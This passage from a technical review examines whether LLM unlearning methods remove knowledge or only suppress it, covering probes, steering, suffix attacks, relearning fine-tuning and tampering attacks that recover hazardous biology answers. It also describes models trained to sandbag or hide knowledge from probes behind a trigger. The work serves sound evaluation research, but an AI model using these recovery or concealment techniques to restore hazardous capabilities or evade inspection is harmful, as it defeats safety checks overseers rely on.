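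The study also compared each model's ordinary answer with the best of 64 sampled answers, scoring both from 0 to 100. The TOFU score measures whether the reply implies the true answer, and the MUSE-News score measures word overlap.

| Model | TOFU, ordinary answer | TOFU, best of 64 | MUSE-News, ordinary answer | MUSE-News, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 |
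| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 80.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 41.3 | 90.9 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | not tested | not tested |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 80.6 |

RMU's best-of-64 score on TOFU is higher than the original model's. Unlearning can't have added knowledge about TOFU's fictional authors, so some of these hits must be luck, and lucky hits are more likely when the 64 outputs are more varied.

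PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), the study's own method, adds a term to NPO that trains the model to make the best possible decoder fail at several layers. Its decoder at layer 28 answered the stag party question with "2 Silicon Valley techies". On a measure of the probability a model assigns to the forget-set text, PARS scored −104.6 on TOFU, compared with −1.8 for the original model and −3.6 for NPO. A model never trained on text about these authors would be unlikely to assign the forget-set text such a low probability, so the PARS model has probably learned to avoid it.

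### Conflicting readings of RMU

Dingeto reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about RMU. His method borrows from a forensic test in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to it. For questions that the model can answer, he takes the hidden state at the end of each option and computes

w = average of (state for the correct option − mean state for the wrong options).

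On a new question, the option whose state points furthest along the direction w counts as the one the model recognises. Adding w to a wrong option's state also changed behaviour, making Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

Dingeto applied this method to models that he or other researchers had trained to hide their knowledge by giving wrong answers. In most of them, it picked the right option 85% to 93% of the time. After unlearning with RMU, the method's accuracy on Gemma-2-9B fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell to 36% after RMU and 38% after NPO. On Zephyr-7B, it stayed somewhat higher, at 46% and 51%.

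These results seem to support the suspicion that fluent models retain hidden knowledge, since the knowledge could be read from the internal states of models that gave fluent wrong answers, but not after RMU. However, those fluent models had learned to underperform rather than to forget, and Dingeto tested no unlearning method that preserves fluency. He also counts an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if fine-tuning might, which is a weaker standard than removal.

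The low reading also doesn't mean that RMU removed the facts. On Zephyr-7B, cancelling two directions had restored most of the lost biology score. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found something similar with harmless geography facts in two Qwen3 models. RMU at layer 27 lowered the score for ranking the true completion first to between 0.47 and 0.60. But when the researchers asked about each candidate separately and compared the probabilities of "Yes", the true answer ranked first for every fact in all eight runs.

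These methods detect different things. Dingeto's method requires the model to mark one option as correct, which RMU may disrupt, while a generative decoder requires only enough trace of the answer to reproduce it. A low score with one method therefore doesn't invalidate a well-controlled recovery with another.

### Why known concepts form clusters

Peleg and colleagues measure the shape of a model's knowledge without asking for any answer. They take a question with its answer and make an anonymous copy in which Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden, Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy and Quidditch becomes Broomball. They average each text's hidden states over its tokens and subtract:

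Δv = h(original text) − h(anonymous copy).

The subtraction cancels most of the effect of the grammar and wording that the two texts share, leaving mainly the effect of the names. If the model retains information about Harry Potter, the names should shift its state in a similar direction whatever the question, so the vectors should form a tight cluster. Unfamiliar names should shift it in scattered directions.

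To measure scatter, they divide the vectors into ten batches, find each batch's average direction and compute the mean squared distance between those directions. The squared distance between two directions at an angle φ is 2 − 2 cos φ, which is 0 if they coincide and 2 if they are at right angles.

In all ten models tested from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the layer 18 vectors for 96 Harry Potter questions were less scattered than those for 100 TOFU questions. In Llama-3-8B, the scatter was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for TOFU, but in Qwen2.5-14B the two values were almost equal, at 1.12 and 1.15.

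The size of the separation depends heavily on the analysis. The two groups were 18.9 standard deviations apart at the layer chosen to maximise the separation, and 3.0 apart in nine of the models at a fixed 80% of the model's depth. In a separate check of the batch size, the separation was 0.74, which is not statistically significant.

There is also a simpler explanation for the clusters. The Harry Potter questions all come from one fictional world, so the same few name changes recur. The TOFU questions concern many authors, each with a different replacement name, so their vectors would scatter more even if the model knew every author well. Peleg and colleagues repeated the comparison with Star Wars and with other Harry Potter questions, but each of those sets also comes from a single fictional world. A fairer test would compare one famous author with one invented author.

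### Four recovery tests after unlearning

Peleg and colleagues then unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three models and tried to recover the knowledge with four tests. The first adds a difference vector to the model's activations and checks whether words from the true answers become more frequent. A score of 0.5 means the vector made no difference. The second searches for a suffix that makes the model answer, and the third puts five solved questions about the same subject before the question. The fourth compares the probabilities the model assigns to answers from the forget set and the retain set, but the paper interprets its score in two contradictory ways, so the table leaves it out.

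The figures are averages over the models and subjects. DPO here uses unrelated retain-set text as the preferred response, instead of refusals. The last row is a simplified version of the Who's Harry Potter method, which trains on answers with the names changed. Of these methods, it is the most clearly aimed at fluent replacements.

| Model | Word overlap with true answers | Steering score | Suffix success | Accuracy change with five examples | Scatter |
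|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.53 | +0.02 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.02 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.98 | +0.03 | 0.54 |
| Changed names | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.52 |

Gradient ascent appears to leave almost nothing to recover, but a zero on the suffix or steering test can't show that the knowledge was removed. The original models, which certainly know Harry Potter, also score zero on the suffix test and below 0.5 on steering.

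The steering data suggest that the gradient-ascent models had probably collapsed on the forgotten subjects. The test drew 500 answers to each of 25 questions, and even with steering, the score for words from the true answers was 0.000 in all nine runs, compared with 0.26 to 0.44 for the original models. A working model trained without any text about Harry Potter would surely produce a correct word occasionally. In eight of the nine runs the steering score was exactly 0.500, the value that results if every answer scores zero with and without steering. The models weren't broken everywhere, since all nine kept at least 80% of their word overlap on the retain set.

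The hidden states of the unlearned models don't show conclusively whether the facts survived. Peleg and colleagues report that gradient ascent left the scatter of Llama-3-8B's hidden states almost unchanged, which they take as a sign of suppression, but this was the case only for Harry Potter. The scatter rose from 0.53 to 0.80 for Star Wars and from 0.42 to 0.75 for Shakespeare. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell for all three subjects, which would suggest that the model knew them better after unlearning.

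The high scores for RMU and NPO are no more informative, because those models had hardly unlearned anything. Their answers overlapped with the truth at least as much as the original models' answers did. It is also hard to see why a suffix would almost always work on the RMU models but never on the nearly identical originals, unless the test ran differently on the two.

Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, scatter correlated with recovery, but the direction depended on the test. More scatter went with less recovery from solved examples (a correlation of −0.51). For steering and the suffix search, higher entropy, a related measure of how widely the vectors spread, went with more recovery (0.48 and 0.45). Peleg and colleagues suggest that solved examples need one coherent direction to revive, while the other attacks benefit from having many directions to exploit, but they haven't tested this. In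 a second analysis with retrained models, another measure of scatter correlated with recovery by steering at −0.45, so the sign can change even within one test. A tester therefore can't tell from scatter alone whether a model's knowledge will be easier or harder to recover.

### What lay behind LUNAR's refusals

LUNAR is a clearer case of a method that leaves a model's output fluent without removing the knowledge. In a 2026 red-teaming exercise, an independent tester examined a Llama-2-7B model that had been trained with LUNAR to say it lacked information about invented contracts. LUNAR had changed the weights almost entirely along one direction, as expected from its training loss. When the tester cancelled that direction, the model gave the answers again.

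The tester could also do this without the original model, by comparing the activations for prompts the model declined with those for prompts it answered. The comparison identified the edited layer and gave a close estimate of the direction. Cancelling the estimated direction recovered a large share of the answers, so those answers must still have been in the weights.

In another experiment, the tester used reinforcement learning to reward answers that resembled the true ones. Recovery rose sharply, mostly through changes in layers before the edit. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge, because the reward carries information about the answers. However, the model had already produced some of them when the tester sampled it repeatedly.

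The exercise covered one model, synthetic contracts and a LUNAR edit in a single layer. Edits in several layers may be harder to undo. The same kind of repair also worked on RMU, which produces garbled output, so the weakness comes from redirecting activations and not from fluency alone.

### Knowledge that the prompt does not activate

All these methods read the internal states that one particular prompt produces. Probes on an ELM model scored close to chance on ordinary biology questions, but Jang and colleagues found that the probes could recover the answers when Hindi filler text came before the question. The weights were the same in both cases, so a tester who tried only the ordinary questions would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge had been removed.

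Developers can also deliberately train a model to hide knowledge from a probe. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly when it saw a trigger and wrongly otherwise, while pushing his own recognition signal towards zero. The signal fell to the level seen for questions whose answers the model had never known, even when he refitted the probe, yet with the trigger the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly. Methods such as PARS could hide knowledge in the same way, because they train against the same kind of decoder that testers use to check them.

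## Recovering knowledge by fine-tuning

A tester who has the model's weights can also run a relearning attack, which involves fine-tuning the unlearned model briefly and measuring how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. The tester doesn't have to guess which prompt or layer would reveal a fact. But fine-tuning can also teach the model facts it didn't have, so a higher score afterwards is evidence of hidden knowledge only if a model that never had the knowledge doesn't improve similarly after the same fine-tuning.

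Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy on questions about facts it has never seen. They generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, which they attribute to spurious correlations in the benchmark. Perhaps the correct options tend to be longer or more specific, and the model learned to pick them.

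Word overlap can overstate how much knowledge fine-tuning recovers in a model that refuses to answer. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, used DPO to train a Llama-2-7B model to answer TOFU questions with "I don't know". The model's word overlap with the true answers was 0.028, compared with 0.381 for a model retrained without the forget set. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the refusing model's score to about 0.38 just by making it answer questions again, without restoring any facts.

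Some recoveries are too large for explanations like these. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an RMU model answered 29.9% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. After fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%. The gain amounts to about 400 more questions, and a model can't learn that many answers from five samples.

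### The held-out-fact test

Deeb and Roger designed their fine-tuning test, which dates from October 2024 and which they revised in 2025, so that the training data can't give the answers away. It has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980.
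2. Unlearn all the facts, using plain sentences that state them.
3. Split the facts at random into five parts of 157. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four parts (628 facts), presented as multiple-choice questions with the right answers.
4. Test the model on the other 157 facts, also as multiple-choice questions.

If unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, retraining the model on 628 of them may also uncover the 157 held out. The 628 facts don't reveal the held-out ones, so any that come back must still have been in the weights.

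Deeb and Roger ran the test on knowledge Llama-3-8B had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they filtered the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. They split the MMLU questions by subject area instead of at random.

They summarise each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's held-out accuracy after fine-tuning) ÷ (original model's held-out accuracy after the same fine-tuning).

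Suppose an unlearned model gives 30% of the held-out dates correctly before fine-tuning and 72% after, while the original model gives 80% correctly after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%.

This measure doesn't correct for guessing. A model that knew none of the dates would get 25% of four-choice questions right, so its recovery rate would be 25/80, or 31%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores in the example gives 47/55, or 85%. The measure also ignores accuracy between unlearning and fine-tuning, so an unlearning method that barely lowered accuracy will get a high recovery rate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes a method meant to resist relearning, deals with this by comparing models that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

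### Pretrained knowledge came back after all three methods

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on material the model should keep by at most 5% of its original value. Two, gradient difference and RMU, tend to garble the model's text. The third, random incorrect answers, turns each wrong option into a fluent sentence and trains the model on these falsehoods, so the model learns that Juan Carlos I became king in 1971, in 1973 and in 1978.

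The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets of pretrained knowledge. Training on falsehoods, the method that keeps output fluent, had lowered accuracy less than the other two before fine-tuning, so it was worse at suppressing the facts. But after fine-tuning, the other two methods, which tend to produce broken text, had no clear advantage.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain loss limits unlearning by protecting parts of the model that also store the forgotten facts. They weakened the retain loss for RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the level of guessing on four-choice questions. Fine-tuning still brought held-out accuracy back to a high level. Recovery often persisted even when they removed the retain loss. A model can therefore lose most of its measurable abilities and still hold the facts it was supposed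 to forget.

The test also worked even though the unlearning data were plain sentences and the fine-tuning data were multiple-choice questions. This mismatch should have made recovery harder, because Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually takes fewer examples when the two formats match.

### Facts taught by fine-tuning behave differently

Deeb and Roger got different results with facts they had taught the model themselves. They fine-tuned the model on invented names and random birth years, then applied the same three methods. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for both gradient difference and random incorrect answers.

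A recovery rate below 35% probably means that fine-tuning recovered almost none of the knowledge. As a control, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best held-out accuracy was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, the control model's recovery rate would be about 31%.

The test can find hidden birthdays. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the dates must have stayed in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the unlearned dates to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly raised it to 83%. This makes real removal more plausible in the two cases where recovery failed, but doesn't prove it, because a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model could also pass the test.

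Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. They have only one dataset of this kind, and the result depended on its details. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning did recover the facts.

These results don't fit a simple division between fluent and degenerate methods. The method that trains on fluent falsehoods behaved like gradient difference on both kinds of facts. RMU, which garbles text, left the most recoverable knowledge of the birthdays.

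They also limit the conclusions we can draw from TOFU, because models also learn its invented facts through fine-tuning. A method may remove such facts but only hide what a model learned in pretraining. So the good results for ReLearn, which came from TOFU and another set of invented people, may not carry over to pretrained knowledge.

### Refusals and email addresses

Chen, Wang and colleagues (*PrivUn*, 2026) compared far more methods, including two that train the model to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then applied the unlearning methods to private details such as email addresses. As a control, they trained another copy of Llama-3.2-3B on the news articles alone.

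The table shows how often each model gave the right detail when asked directly, when the prompt included a few examples, and after fine-tuning on 50 examples. In the main run, the methods unlearned 20% of the private details. The last column comes from a run in which they unlearned 50%. All figures for unlearned models cover only the details that the method targeted.

| Model | Direct question (%) | With examples (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Passes through the 50 examples | After fine-tuning, 50% run (%) |
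|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 3 | – |
| Trained without the emails | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 3 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 10 | 30.8 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 3 | 56.6 |
| Task vector | 2.9 | 12.7 | 66.1 | 3 | 64.8 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 10 | 16.5 |
| Random labels | 12.3 | 37.3 | 65.9 | 3 | 62.9 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 1.6 | 22.7 | 66.7 | 3 | 61.9 |
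| "I don't know" training | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 | 3 | 65.7 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10 | 67.9 |

Except with RMU, fine-tuning recovered far more of the details from the unlearned models than from the control, so most of these models still held many of them. Fine-tuning also recovered 13.1% from the control, so some details would have been recovered even if unlearning had removed them. Many business addresses can be inferred from a person's name and employer, and Llama's pretraining data may have included some of the Enron emails, which are public.

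The control was trained for three passes over the examples, while the gradient-ascent, RMU and DPO models were trained for ten, so it is an imperfect match for those three. The extra training may also explain why the DPO model scored higher than the original.

After "I don't know" training, the model gave the right detail in response to direct questions slightly more often than the original did, so the training hadn't hidden the details. Despite appearances, the row for this model is therefore not strong evidence that refusals hide knowledge.

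DPO is a better test of the suspicion about fluent refusals. The DPO model never gave a private detail when asked directly, but a few examples in the prompt brought its score back to the original model's level, and fine-tuning raised it to 66.0%. The gradient ascent model, trained for the same number of passes, resisted the examples and reached 54.3% after fine-tuning. In the 50% run the gap was much wider, at 67.9% for DPO and 30.8% for gradient ascent. General damage doesn't explain gradient ascent's lower figure, because that model still answered questions about the news almost as well as the original. These comparisons support the suspicion. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model towards a specific alternative answer makes brittle, easily reversed changes.

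RMU's low recovery is harder to interpret because the model had lost much more than the emails. Its score on the news questions also fell, from 27.4 to 8.4. Fifty examples may be too few to repair such a model, whereas Deeb and Roger used 628 and recovered most of what RMU had hidden.

The details that the methods had not targeted provide further evidence of suppression. Gradient ascent used only 20% of the private details, yet the model also stopped giving the other 80%, scoring 0.4% on them. Fine-tuning raised that score to 54.7%. Gradient ascent therefore probably taught the model to avoid a kind of answer and left the individual facts in place.

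Refusal training stands out much less in Chen and colleagues' smaller test on TOFU, which asked for authors' birthplaces and dates of birth. After fine-tuning, the model trained to answer "I don't know" gave 27.4% of the unlearned facts, compared with 26.2% for gradient ascent, 32.1% for DPO and 38.1% for NPO. The control scored 2.1%. The percentages imply about 84 questions, so "I don't know" training and gradient ascent differ by one question.

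In the same experiment on GPT-2-Large, an older model, fine-tuning brought the original model to 46.7% and the control, which was trained without the emails, to 42.1%. Without the control's score, readers would probably take a score of 40% for an unlearned model as a serious leak, when nearly all of it could come from the fine-tuning and from guessable addresses.

### Benign relearning

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can restore the forgotten answers even when the fine-tuning data is harmless and doesn't contain them. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning. In one example, an author in the TOFU dataset has written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning by gradient ascent, Phi-1.5 gave the second title as "Tensor Law". They then fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, and it named *Le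 Petit Sultan* again.

They ran a similar experiment on a Llama-2-7B model unlearned with the Who's Harry Potter method, which trains on fluent replacements. When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model output "Emily". After fine-tuning on excerpts from the books with every mention of Hermione Granger removed, it output her name. With both this method and gradient ascent, fine-tuning recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning.

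The recovery of memorised text is even harder to explain as new learning. Hu and colleagues made a model memorise part of a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn the text, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about main characters such as Ron Weasley, which can't teach a model the novel's exact wording. They gave the model the first half of each of 15 passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the book. The match fell from 0.84 to 0.19 after gradient ascent and rose to 0.78 after fine-tuning. With NPO, it fell to 0.03 and rose to 0.72.

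Their results on hazardous knowledge are less clear. They fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr-7B models on general, publicly available information, and a language model graded the answers to WMDP questions from 1 to 10. For gradient ascent, the grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2, slightly above the original model's 5.92. But the unlearned model wrote very poor text, so some of that rise may reflect better prose. The results for RMU also depended on the test, as fine-tuning easily restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

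To find out why benign relearning works, Hu and colleagues ran a small experiment with lists of first names. A model memorised lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. The model then produced the pair in 100% of tests if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, 97% if it had appeared five times, 23% if three times, and 0% if once. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had left the link between them intact, so making "Anthony" likely again was enough to bring back "Mark".

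### Sentence form matters more than topic

*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, from February 2026, found that relearning depends more on the form of the sentences than on whether they relate to the forgotten subject. Hu and colleagues had expected related text to work best. The paper points out that an earlier benchmark, which had credited topic, gave the more relevant datasets more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of their advantage disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter nearly as well as passages about him did.

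A cleaner experiment used TOFU, with a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned ten authors. The aim was to recover the authors' full names from questions that gave only details such as a birthplace and a date of birth. The researchers compared two sets of fine-tuning data:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or what genre they write in. The names appear in these texts.
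- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of other authors, who were never in the forget set.

Fine-tuning on questions with the same form worked better than fine-tuning on questions about the same topic after all three unlearning methods tested, including gradient ascent and NPO. In one set of results, the questions with the same form recovered 80% of the names after 23 training steps, while those on the same topic recovered none. Neither kind recovered any names from a model trained without the ten authors, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

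Fine-tuning recovers more knowledge when its data has the same form as the unlearned text, even if the test questions have a different form. In another experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn articles that included a biochemistry review. They then took sentences from the review and replaced the important terms with nonsense, so that a family of enzymes became a "granular heliocentric family of stalactites". Fine-tuning on these sentences restored the lost answers almost completely within about 24 steps. Nonsense questions and answers modelled on the test questions worked less well.

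This fits the study's prompting result, in which supplying the standard opening of the answer brought back the missing name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar sentences makes that suppressed opening likely again. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning weakened the shared pattern, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer came back.

Sentence form may matter less for methods that act on activations. Huu-Tien and colleagues took models unlearned with methods like RMU and fine-tuned them on a few samples. Only samples from the forget set or related to it restored the knowledge fully. Biology samples also restored cybersecurity knowledge, which they can't have taught. RMU's disturbance depends on the model detecting hazardous material, so fine-tuning may need to include such material to weaken the disturbance.

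### Why refusals may be easy to undo

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also tested refusals directly, using the same TOFU questions. Models trained with DPO or on "I don't know" answers stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. But after fine-tuning on questions of the same form, the refusing models recovered almost all the names within a few steps, while the other models recovered more slowly and less completely.

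The finding about sentence form suggests a reason, though this is an inference that the study did not test. The probability of answering with a name in its usual sentence is

p(opening | question) × p(name | question, opening),

where the opening is something like "The author's full name is". Refusal training makes a few stock openings such as "I don't know" very likely, which pushes the first factor towards zero. Plain refusal training has no term for the second factor at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first factor falls from 0.95 to 0.001 while the second stays at 0.9. The model now almost never gives the name. Fine-tuning on other authors' names trains the model to use the old opening again, and once the first factor is back at 0.95, the probability of the name is back at 0.86.

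Gradient ascent and NPO also lower the probability of the name itself, so restoring the opening may not restore everything. But they largely share the weakness when all the forgotten answers begin alike, as the 90% result shows. If this explanation is right, a refusal is easy to undo because it is uniform and comes at the start of the answer, not because it is fluent. A fluent method that trained on varied answers and lowered the probability of the fact wherever it appeared would not have the same weakness.

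Gradient ascent may also be more resistant to recovery partly because it damages the model. In the same study, a model had unlearned the original TOFU questions, apparently with gradient ascent, and its answers about authors it was supposed to remember had a word overlap of only 0.10 with the true answers. A few steps of fine-tuning may not be enough to repair such a model. The experiment did not ensure that the refusing and non-refusing models had lost equally little of their other knowledge, which a fair comparison would require.

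## Fluent and degenerate methods compared under the same tests

Recovery rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study chose its own model, forget set and attacks. A few studies have tested both fluent and degenerate methods on the same model, but their results conflict on which kind leaves more hidden knowledge.

### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Every method trained on the same 1,600 forget-set excerpts and up to 1,600 retain-set excerpts from Wikipedia. Three of the methods were gradient difference, RMU and ELM, and the other five were:

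- **RMU with latent adversarial training (RMU+LAT)** applies RMU while an adversary perturbs the model's activations.
- **Representation Noising (RepNoise)** makes activations on forget-set text resemble random noise.
- **Representation Rerouting (RR)** turns those activations at right angles to their original direction.
- **Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR)** trains against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes the model.
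- **PullBack & proJect (PB&J)** applies projections to the activations that harm forget-set performance most and other outputs least.

The researchers saved eight versions per method and reported the one with the best "unlearning score":

score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in usefulness) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 25%).

Half of the usefulness measure comes from MT-Bench and half from two multiple-choice tests. A perfect method would score 1. RR scored 0.96 and ELM 0.95, while gradient difference scored 0.17 and TAR 0.09, mainly because the models those last two methods produced could hardly write coherent text.

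Five of the eleven attacks change only the prompt. The other six tamper with the model by perturbing its internal states, deleting some weights or fine-tuning it. Each attack had to work on every question at once, so it couldn't succeed by forcing the answer to one particular question.

In the table, MT-Bench scores range from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the share of accuracy lost in unlearning that tampering restored. The original model scored 0.78 on MT-Bench and 70% on WMDP-Bio.

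| Method | MT-Bench | WMDP-Bio after unlearning (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | Share of loss regained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB&J | 0.78 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85 |
| ELM | 0.76 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102 |
| RR | 0.76 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.71 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84 |
| RepNoise | 0.71 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.13 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93 |
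| TAR | 0.12 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19 |

The model unlearned with ELM, the only method here with an explicit loss term for fluency, regained all the biology knowledge it had lost. It also gained the most from the prompt attacks, which fits the result with Hindi filler text. But the model unlearned with gradient difference, which could barely write afterward, still regained 93% of what it had lost, so its broken prose was not a sign that the knowledge was gone.

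TAR is the exception, but its training may explain this, rather than the fluency of its output. The model was trained to resist fine-tuning, and only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. Che and colleagues call this robustness "unremarkable" because the model had become so useless.

The fine-tuning results are good evidence of suppression. One training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. A 25-point gain is about 320 more correct answers, far more than 64 excerpts could teach. Che and colleagues say all of their fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes other runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps.

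### How much the correlation shows

The table is enough to calculate whether better writers recover more, although Che and colleagues' own analysis concerns how the attacks relate to one another. Let x be a method's MT-Bench score and y its accuracy after the best tampering attack, as a fraction. The means are 0.581 and 0.613, and the correlation is

r = Σ(x − 0.581)(y − 0.613) ÷ √[Σ(x − 0.581)² · Σ(y − 0.613)²] ≈ 0.126 ÷ 0.217 ≈ 0.58.

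At first sight this supports the suspicion about fluent models. But TAR alone contributes 0.116 of the 0.126 in the numerator, and the result changes completely depending on which methods are included:

| Methods included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.58 |
| Without TAR | −0.12 |
| Without gradient difference | 0.96 |
| Without either | 0.67 |

The correlation becomes nearly perfect if gradient difference is left out and disappears if TAR is left out. Even with all eight methods, a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The methods also aren't a random sample, since five of them work by altering activations.

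MT-Bench also doesn't test writing about the forgotten subject or topics near it, where a model can do far worse than it does elsewhere. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested this on versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that had unlearned the Challenger space shuttle disaster, using ten harmless questions that contained the word "Challenger" but were not about the disaster. RMU produced gibberish every time. Gradient difference gave badly degraded answers, often repetitive or incoherent, while NPO rarely produced gibberish.

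RR and ELM have the same MT-Bench score, and so the same x value in the correlation. But Che and colleagues describe a related safety model, also trained with RR, as designed to answer harmful requests with incoherent, random-seeming text. If the biology version behaves similarly, the two methods write completely differently about the forgotten subject, which could matter a lot for the correlation.

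ELM is the only method clearly trained to write fluently about forget-set text. It reached 71% after tampering, compared with 57% to 67% for gradient difference and the methods that disturb activations. This slightly favours the suspicion that fluent output is a sign of hidden knowledge, but ELM is only one method, and several of the others came within a few points of the original model's 70%, which left little room for a difference to show.

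### RMU, NPO and refusal training

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of the 2023 model Zephyr-7B. One was a public RMU version. They trained the other two themselves, one with NPO plus a retain loss and one with DPO to prefer refusals, drawn from a list of 80 wordings, over true answers.

They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model couldn't score low just by declining to answer. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU.

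| Test | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | Refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, no attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelling one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
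| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Refusal training appears to do worst under the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to earlier layers. The correct letter was still readable partway through the network, even though the final output no longer favoured it. RMU's disturbance starts in an early layer, so the lens shows little except noise from there on.

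The other attacks gave the opposite result. RMU recovered furthest in each, followed by refusal training and then NPO. A tester who used only the lens would conclude that the fluent method hides the most knowledge, but one who used only fine-tuning would conclude that RMU does.

Even the ranking of methods after fine-tuning depends on whether the prompt uses a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Zephyr-7B normally receives questions inside this template, but the figures in the table come from prompts without it. With the template, fine-tuning on five samples brought refusal training to 60.7% and RMU to 60.3%, a difference easily explained by chance, while NPO reached 47.6%.

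Łucki and colleagues trained an early version of the refusal model only on prompts in the chat template. It scored 28.7% on WMDP-Bio with the template but 46.8% without it, which shows that refusal training can be superficial and that the model still had much of its biology knowledge. The researchers then trained on prompts in both formats, which closed this gap.

They see signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO because it resisted most of the attacks better than the other methods. But fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless retain-set samples fully restored the knowledge in all three models, so NPO had made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Some of NPO's resistance may come from heavier training, since it used ten times the learning rate of refusal training and made three passes through the data instead of two.

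### Fluency and accuracy in a single model

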